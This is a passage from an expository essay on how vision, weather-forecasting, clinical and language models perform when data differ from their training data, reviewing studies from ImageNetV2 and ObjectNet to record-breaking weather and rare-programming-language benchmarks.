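One possible reason was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test. In that case, newer models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. They actually gained slightly more, roughly following a straight line:

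new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they built another set from the ten most frequently selected images in each category, the models scored about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* how the matching could have produced harder photographs. They compare it to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by flipping every coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and look two-headed. Similarly, some of the Flickr photographs had high selection frequencies partly by luck. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy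 remained unexplained.

ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new photographs of a familiar kind, and better evidence that an unfamiliar test set may be harder.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied how objects were photographed. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. The researchers paid workers to photograph household objects at home, and randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. Almost 6,000 people sent in 95,824 pictures. The researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

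On those 113 object classes, six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly named about 95% of the objects in the pictures.

The accuracy of one of these classifiers, ResNet-152, differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles, and 20 between rotations. Accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level when only the better conditions were included. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers ranked the conditions by their results within each category, and some rotations had few pictures.

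ResNet-152 initially classified 29% of ObjectNet pictures correctly. Retraining its last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised this to 39%. Using 64 pictures per category raised it to 50%, which still left half of the test pictures misclassified.

Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, while ImageNet classifiers learned mostly from pictures of one. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 pictures and tested classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Overall accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results, but a gap of at least 15 points remained on Borji's most generous assumptions. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people would struggle to recognise. Clutter explains part of the original drop, but unusual positions and backgrounds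 still make these classifiers much less accurate.

### Accuracy on the line

On both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, classifiers that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on the new pictures. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in many other tests. When each model's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on ordinary data, the points lie close to a line. This held for models with different designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. Developers can therefore often use accuracy on ordinary data to predict accuracy on shifted data, and choosing a different architecture usually brings no robustness beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

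Some of the tests came from *WILDS*, a collection of shifts that occur in practice (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). Miller and colleagues found strong correlations on its satellite images and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones on its images of tissue samples and on some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

Recht and colleagues had already suggested how a line could arise. In their model, each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Its accuracy is then

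Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test has a higher μ. If σ stays the same, the value in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. Suppose it falls by 0.5. A classifier with 80% on the old test will get 63% on the new one, and a classifier with 95% will get 87%. Better classifiers stay ahead and lose less.

Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which is not true if they use different cues. In the animal example, the background classifier's accuracy falls from 95% on the original photographs to 50% on the new ones, while the shape classifier's stays at 90%. A line is therefore most likely where competing models share their shortcuts or where the new data differ mainly in being harder.

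### Training on the web

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the categories, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. CLIP did much better than ImageNet-trained classifiers on the older tests of unfamiliar images.

Newer models have closed most of the gap that ObjectNet revealed. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for a Meta model of the same general type as CLIP, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images without captions or labels. Its developers froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. They tested several other models the same way, including its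 predecessor, DINOv2.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (shared categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% |
| DINOv2, classifier trained on ImageNet | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, classifier trained on ImageNet | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |
| Perception Encoder, classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

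ImageNet accuracy no longer predicts ObjectNet accuracy well. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2 is almost 6 points higher than the 2019 formula predicts.

The last two rows are for the same pretrained model. Adding a classifier trained on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 4 points, but its ObjectNet accuracy was 8 points lower. SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, shows the same pattern, with 88.0% on ObjectNet zero-shot and 78.6% with the added classifier. One would expect this if models learn ImageNet's shortcuts when trained on its photographs. However, the zero-shot figures and the others come from different papers, which may have scored ObjectNet differently.

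High scores on ObjectNet do not necessarily mean these models can recognise objects in positions they have never seen. The billions of web images they were trained on probably include many chairs lying on their sides. ObjectNet's own pictures have also been online since 2019, and Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around each one to help people find copies in training sets.

### Pictures unlike those on the web

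A model may score well on a robustness test because it was trained on similar pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem. The standard test of robustness to distortion had been ImageNet-C, which adds effects such as blur, noise and compression to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues easily found similar images in LAION, a huge public collection of web pictures used to train many models. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that test sets based on artistic style overlap with LAION.

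They therefore invented six distortions that they thought would be very rare online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat or chair. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and at the strongest levels either people or a standard vision model can only guess.

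One large model trained on LAION and then on ImageNet got 99.8% right on the undistorted photographs. With the distortions, its accuracy averaged 57%, ranging from 88.2% for a checkerboard of light and dark squares to 24.6% for stickers. Li and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on about 336,000 images with the same distortions, and the average rose to 88%. Training on the distortions therefore recovered about 31 of the roughly 43 points that the original model lost. The other 12 or so may reflect information that the distortions destroyed. This split is approximate, because the retrained model may have learned shortcuts specific to the distortions.

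Nineteen people also took the test, with two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The best of the 58 models in the main comparison roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The models and people made mistakes on quite different pictures, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models were partly relying on background pixels. A model that uses several shortcuts can still benefit from them after a shift if the distortion leaves some intact.

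Exposure to a type of change doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of ordinary edit, including compression and changes in brightness. These edits are common online, but they still altered the models' internal descriptions of images and made classifiers that used those descriptions less accurate. Some of the weakness may come from how a network uses what it has detected. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that when new data differ from a vision model's pretraining data, its middle layers provide much more robust descriptions than its final ones.

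### Better handling of shift, or a wider training set?

The newest general-purpose models do well on some shifted tests, but it is hard to tell how novel those tests are. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, created six kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting shapes and tracing paths. They trained small models on 600,000 ordinary puzzles, then tested them on new ordinary puzzles and on a shifted set with changes such as larger grids, different construction rules or a different appearance. With standard training, the models were about half as accurate on the shifted set. PaliGemma 2, for example, scored 62.6% on the new ordinary puzzles and 31.5% on the shifted ones.

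Without this training, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 86.1% to 74.7%, and GPT-6 Astra from 82.2% to 71.4%. These losses of about 11 points are much smaller than PaliGemma 2's 31. But the shifted set differs partly in having harder puzzles, and the shift is defined relative to the small models' training data. Claude Opus 5.5, also without this training, started at 62.8%, close to PaliGemma 2, and fell to 40.0%. If its 23-point loss is a fair measure of the added difficulty at that level of accuracy, only about 8 of PaliGemma 2's 31 points came from the shift itself. This estimate is rough because the two models are very different and Han and colleagues tested the larger models on only a tenth of the puzzles.

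Scale has clearly changed which test data count as shifted. Blur and compression were outside the training distribution of a classifier trained on ImageNet but are inside that of a model trained on the web. The LAION-trained model gained 30 points from training on the new distortions, which suggests that familiarity still matters a great deal when test data fall outside even this wider distribution.

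Newer models also did much better than older ones on the distortions in *LAION-C*, which were new to both, so training on images like the test images doesn't explain all of their improvement. The LAION-trained model averaged 57% before it had trained on any of these distortions, compared with about 6% for guessing. Broad training therefore seems to have taught models something about recognising objects that carries over to unfamiliar images, though the newer models also have different architectures, which may explain some of the difference. For image recognition, the strongest version of Chollet's claim, that a model fails once its input is unlike its training data, is wrong. Accuracy usually falls gradually, by an amount that depends on which cues the change removes.

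## What happens when the world changes after training

The photograph tests compare sets of pictures that researchers deliberately collected, but a model in daily use can meet a shift that nobody planned. Its weights stay fixed while the world changes, so a model that was right at release can be wrong a year later. Some of the clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can use decades of data to identify conditions beyond anything on record.

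### How a correct model becomes wrong

If p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) are the input distribution and the answer probabilities at time t, a frozen model's average error is

error(t) = Σ p_t(x) · p_t(y|x) · ℓ(f(x; θ*), y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and answers. The weights θ* don't depend on t, so the error can change only through covariate shift, which changes the inputs, or concept shift, which changes the right answers to them.

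A day hotter than any on record is an example of covariate shift. As an example of concept shift, suppose a model has learned that each patient ahead of you in the queue for a hospital scanner adds 10 minutes to your wait. The hospital then buys a second scanner, so each patient now adds only 5 minutes. With six patients ahead of you, the model still predicts an hour, but the actual wait is 30 minutes.

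Nothing in the model shows that its prediction is wrong, and the right answer usually isn't known yet when the model is used. If the queues are as long as they were before the second scanner arrived, the model receives the same inputs as when it was correct. Its weights haven't changed either, so it gives the same predictions with the same confidence. Someone has to record the actual waiting times to find the error.

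### Ageing in ordinary prediction models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the error of prediction models changes over time after training. They applied four standard types of model, including linear regression and a neural network, to each of 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital, flight delays at US airports and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from some time later. They divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means the error had not changed.

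Performance got worse as the model aged in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. The decline was often gradual, but one neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed fairly low but errors became much more variable, which someone tracking only the average would miss.

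Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, and they describe ageing as a separate phenomenon that drift in the data doesn't fully explain. But by the formula above, a frozen model's expected error can rise only if something in the data changes. Their results are better evidence that the change can be too subtle to notice in a chart of the quantity the model predicts. The 91% figure also includes mild declines, and a model trained on a single year has little chance to learn how one year differs from another.

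Using a model in a new place can have the same effect as using it at a later time. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63, lower than previously reported, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The model caught 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

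*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic has since released a second version, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The second version's AUC was higher, at 0.82 to 0.92, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff still received many false alarms.

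These figures compare hospitals rather than dates, so they don't show that the model became less accurate over time. The range of AUCs could come from differences in patients and record-keeping, or from the evaluation method, since many evaluations count only the highest score each patient received. It can't come from differences in how common sepsis is, because AUC doesn't depend on that. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that it will get the accuracy measured elsewhere.

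### Record-breaking weather

Traditional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Given the current state of the atmosphere, they predict its state some hours later, then use that prediction as the next input. The laws of physics don't change as the climate warms, so warming is close to a pure case of the inputs changing while the rule to be learned stays the same. A weather record is also easy to define because it lies outside the range of past values for a single variable, so there is no need to decide what "between the training examples" means in thousands of dimensions.

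In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land into small grid cells and found, for each cell and calendar month, the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, conditions went beyond these limits 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

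Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole of 2020, all three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. GraphCast and FuXi, but not Pangu-Weather, also forecast temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES did better at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and smaller beyond five days.

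The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far a record exceeded the previous one, as if the predictions for each location had a soft upper limit near its training maximum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They also found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than AI models, though only a handful of the studies covered such events. AI models were competitive on extremes that occur in their training data. They mostly did better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, and worse on the intensity of the strongest events.

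### Forecasting an average or a range

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who co-wrote the review, described the three AI models as an "older generation" in Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). Each produces a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi to minimize absolute error. The average of the possible outcomes has the smallest expected squared error and their median has the smallest expected absolute error, and both are rarely extreme.

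Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39, so a forecaster who minimizes that error will never predict a record, even with perfect knowledge of the odds, and will be 3 degrees too low whenever one occurs. The underestimates that Zhang and colleagues found, including their growth with the size of the record, could partly result from this averaging.

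However, the example doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors. HRES simulates one possible future instead of averaging many, but that alone isn't enough to make errors on records smaller. A forecaster who picked 36 or 42 at random would have an average squared error of 18 on record days, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models from Google, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

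A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, so its main problem had been that its range was too narrow. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected version on scores that also penalise false alarms.

These comparisons depend heavily on which data are treated as the true temperature. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, but had no consistent lead when they used ERA5. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again missed fewer records, 50% to 52% compared with 62% to 63%.

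*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. In two-day forecasts judged against ERA5, their errors on a score for record-breaking conditions were 18% to 34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind. In a repeat of the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, the ranking for temperature changed with the reference data, but HRES still had smaller errors on the wind records that occurred.

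For heat that beat the old records by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum, the AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based one grew to between 55% and 62%. Most of that lead came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Only 28 cases occurred, and on those, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one. The larger lead is therefore weak evidence that AI models can forecast extraordinary heat when it happens.

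### Storms stronger than any in training

A record temperature in one place may still be within the range of a global model's training data, since a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. They retrained the weather model FourCastNet after removing every training sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

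Lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. The removed samples had pressures below 988 hectopascals, and the test storms fell below 970. The retrained model's forecasts barely went below 980. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in training, the model predicted it would weaken. Versions trained on all the data, or on an equally small set that kept the strong storms, did fairly well, so the smaller amount of data didn't cause the poor forecasts.

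The retrained model predicted ordinary weather and the paths of the storms as well as the others did, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. Nothing in its forecasts of a moderate storm indicated that they were wrong.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model regained some of its ability to predict them there. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did as well as the version trained on all the data. It had evidently learned something about strong cyclones that applied across oceans. The training data had always included equally low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

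The same kind of transfer may explain why two AI weather models forecast a storm in Dubai with more rain than any in their training data for that area. In April 2024, the storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours across an area 100 km wide, where the most in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, though FuXi stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have been a stronger test, but it was too expensive.

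These results support a modified version of Chollet's argument. The models could forecast an event that was new to a place if their training data included similar events elsewhere, which takes more than memorizing local weather. But FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to very strong ones. The AI ensembles' good results on local records don't show whether newer models can do this, and nobody has published the same experiment on them.

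Tropical cyclones also show how much new training data can improve a model. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it still underestimated peak winds, partly because the coarse data used to train such models underestimate them too. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a new model on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It forecast intensity more accurately than HAFS, a specialised US physics-based model. Part of the earlier underestimate therefore came from a gap in the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate.

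### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections and that other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses, and so many did this at once that requests backed up and some cars waited too long for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After this outage, it began updating the whole fleet so that cars would receive information about power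 cuts and cross more decisively.

If this account is right, dark traffic lights were not new to the cars, but thousands of dark lights at once overwhelmed the system around the cars. In that case, a procedure designed for one scale failed at another, which is little evidence of whether the neural networks misread the scene. A single case can prove that a type of failure happens, but not how often it happens or whether human drivers would have done better. The account also comes from the company itself and doesn't give the number of cars that got stuck.

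### Monitoring, retraining and current documents

The most direct way to detect that a model has aged is to keep comparing its outputs with what happens. This works well for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, which can be checked within a day. It is harder in a hospital, where an alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Developers can also monitor the inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But this misses any change in how inputs relate to answers, as with the second scanner, and it can raise an alarm when the model is working well. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years despite visible drift in their data, and concluded that drift alone is a poor sign that a model needs retraining.

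Many developers retrain on a schedule. Alet and colleagues, for example, retrained their cyclone model for each test year on data up to the end of the year before. The model still hasn't been trained on anything that changes between two rounds of training, and a fixed schedule may be too slow for a model that fails abruptly. Retraining also can't teach a model about an event that hasn't happened yet. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from physics-based climate models, which would help only as far as the simulations are realistic.

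Retraining produces a different model, which developers need to test again. In Vela and colleagues' hospital data, a patient's age or sex could raise the predicted wait, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the model was trained. Updating the weights continuously would shorten the gaps between versions, but new learning can overwrite old skills.

A common remedy for language models is to change the input and leave the weights as they are. Software searches a collection of current documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A model asked who leads a country can then copy the new name from a recent article, even though it learned the old one in training. This only works if somebody has written the answer down, the search finds it, and the model uses the passage instead of the older information. Waymo now uses a similar remedy by sending its cars information about power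 cuts, which depends on somebody knowing about the outage.

A model can also fail to use current information correctly. Every AI weather forecast starts from an up-to-date description of the atmosphere. FourCastNet received accurate data on storms that had already grown stronger than any it had trained on, but still predicted that they would weaken.

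## Whether language models retrieve patterns or compute answers

A weather model does one task, so its developers know what went into its training and can check what is missing. People use LLMs for almost any task that can be put into words, and nobody can list everything in the text used to train them. Chollet attributes the versatility of LLMs to their store of vector programs, from which the prompt selects one. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that a model is helpless when a problem has "no direct equivalent in its training data".

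### Three ways to add two numbers

Retrieval could mean looking up a stored answer or applying a stored rule, and the two lead to different mistakes. One of Chollet's examples, adding 4357 and 8936 written out digit by digit, can illustrate the difference.

A model might have stored the answer, 13,293, from a training text that contained this sum. If so, it could not answer a sum that was not in its training data.

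It might instead have learned many narrow rules, such as that the answer ends in 3 if the last digits are 7 and 6, or that a number near 4,000 plus a number near 9,000 is near 13,000. A hundred rules of the first kind give the correct last digit of any sum. A model like this can answer many new sums, but it goes wrong where its rules have gaps or conflict.

Or the model might have learned the procedure children learn at school, adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying 1 whenever a column reaches 10. This works for numbers of any length. A model that used it could still make mistakes, and would make them more often on longer sums, but its accuracy wouldn't depend on how common the digits were.

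Chollet says that a Transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, reaches very high but imperfect accuracy after training on hundreds of thousands of examples of adding two four-digit numbers. Even 500,000 examples would cover less than 1% of the 81 million possible pairs, so the network can't be relying on stored answers.

He also says that LLMs adding without running code are right only about 70% of the time, and more often when the digits are common, though he doesn't name the models. Narrow rules would produce this pattern, because training would provide more and better rules for common digits. Chollet's explanation, that the network interpolates between sums it has seen, predicts much the same pattern. The disagreement about arithmetic is therefore mainly over whether models use narrow rules or general procedures.

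### Changing a familiar problem

A common test is to take a problem that appears often in training data and change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model that works out its answer should get the new version right, while one that retrieves it will repeat the old answer.

One example is the old trick question of whether a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers is heavier. They weigh the same. Chollet reports that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT also gave this answer when asked about 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers.

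The Monty Hall problem is a harder case. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three. But if the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens not to reveal the car, switching wins only half the time. The two versions can differ by a few words. According to Chollet, LLMs tend to give the standard answer to any variation.

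In the Alice riddle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The method is the same whatever the numbers are, so changing them tests whether a model has a general method. A model that had only memorised the answer 3 would be right when M is 2 but wrong when M is 5. Chollet says that LLMs generally got the riddle right with the numbers common online, and often got it wrong with others.

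Individual failures of this kind are weak evidence. People fall for trick questions too, and one wrong answer doesn't show how often a model would get similar questions right. Developers also correct well-known failures by training models on better answers. Chollet claims that the models fail again when the prompts are changed slightly, but testing this claim requires many new questions.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the idea on 11 tasks that LLMs did well, changing an assumption behind each one while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. They also invented a programming language called ThonPy, identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops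 and asked whether an opening was legal.

A model might fail such a task just because it ignored the instruction. Wu and colleagues checked for this with an easier question that depended on the same change, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40).

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer.

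The drop alone doesn't prove this. Someone who adds reliably in base 10 will probably make more mistakes in base 9, but that doesn't mean they memorised their base-10 answers, because practice also makes a general procedure more reliable. The results rule out a procedure that works equally well whatever the task's rules are, but they don't show whether the model learned narrow rules or a general procedure that it carries out badly when the task's rules are unfamiliar.

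### How probability affects the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because developers train LLMs mainly to predict the next word of internet text, an LLM would do better when the task is common, when the right answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks where probability should make no difference, such as decoding a message.

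They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Some used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when common or probable | Accuracy when rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
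| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

In one case, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

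Stored answers can't explain all of GPT-4's results, because it correctly reversed about half of the improbable word sequences, which it is very unlikely to have seen before. But its accuracy depended on how probable the answer was, which would not happen if it were using a reliable general procedure.

A model could get these results by combining an imperfect calculation with its knowledge of what people usually write. For example, if it has narrowed a coded message down to two candidates, the right one might be four times as likely judging by the letters alone. But if the wrong one is ten times as common in ordinary text, combining the two makes the wrong one 2.5 times as likely. This method is sensible for predicting text, where the more common sentence is usually the right guess, but it works badly for decoding an unusual message.

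McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes so that they could see what made mistakes more likely. Their percentages therefore do not estimate how often GPT-4 failed in normal use.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many other cases in which a small change to a question causes a large drop in accuracy. Some involve tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, such as asking what someone would expect to find in a mislabelled box. GPT-4 often failed these tests. According to the survey, newer models, including the early reasoning model o1-mini, solve many standard versions but can still fail after simple changes.

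### The same problems in rare programming languages

Researchers can also test whether a model knows a method or just its familiar form by keeping a programming problem the same and changing only the language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) did this in *EsoLang-Bench* with five languages that programmers invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run around a two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda builds everything by combining a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

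In principle, each of these languages can express any program that Python can. But the code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 public projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. These languages also have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them.

The test has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass six checks to count as correct. Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the full documentation for each language.

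The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, the highest score was GPT-5.4's 9 of 80 (11.2%) in Befunge-98, after seeing error messages and trying again up to five times. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter in these languages, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

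GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 mostly followed the language's rules but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and would not run.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to leaving the training distribution. The models' Python scores show that they knew suitable algorithms. But Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the rare languages are also awkward by design, and an experienced Python programmer would find it hard to sort a list with Brainfuck's eight commands. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a language's unfamiliarity from the effect of its difficulty.

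### What changed when the models could run their programs

A follow-up study a few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), produced very different results. It used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. This time, the models worked as coding agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and reuse their files on later problems. They could submit up to three attempts per problem to the hidden checks, which reported only how many checks each attempt had passed.

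| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public projects on GitHub | 125 | 11 | 86 | 2,028 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
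| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

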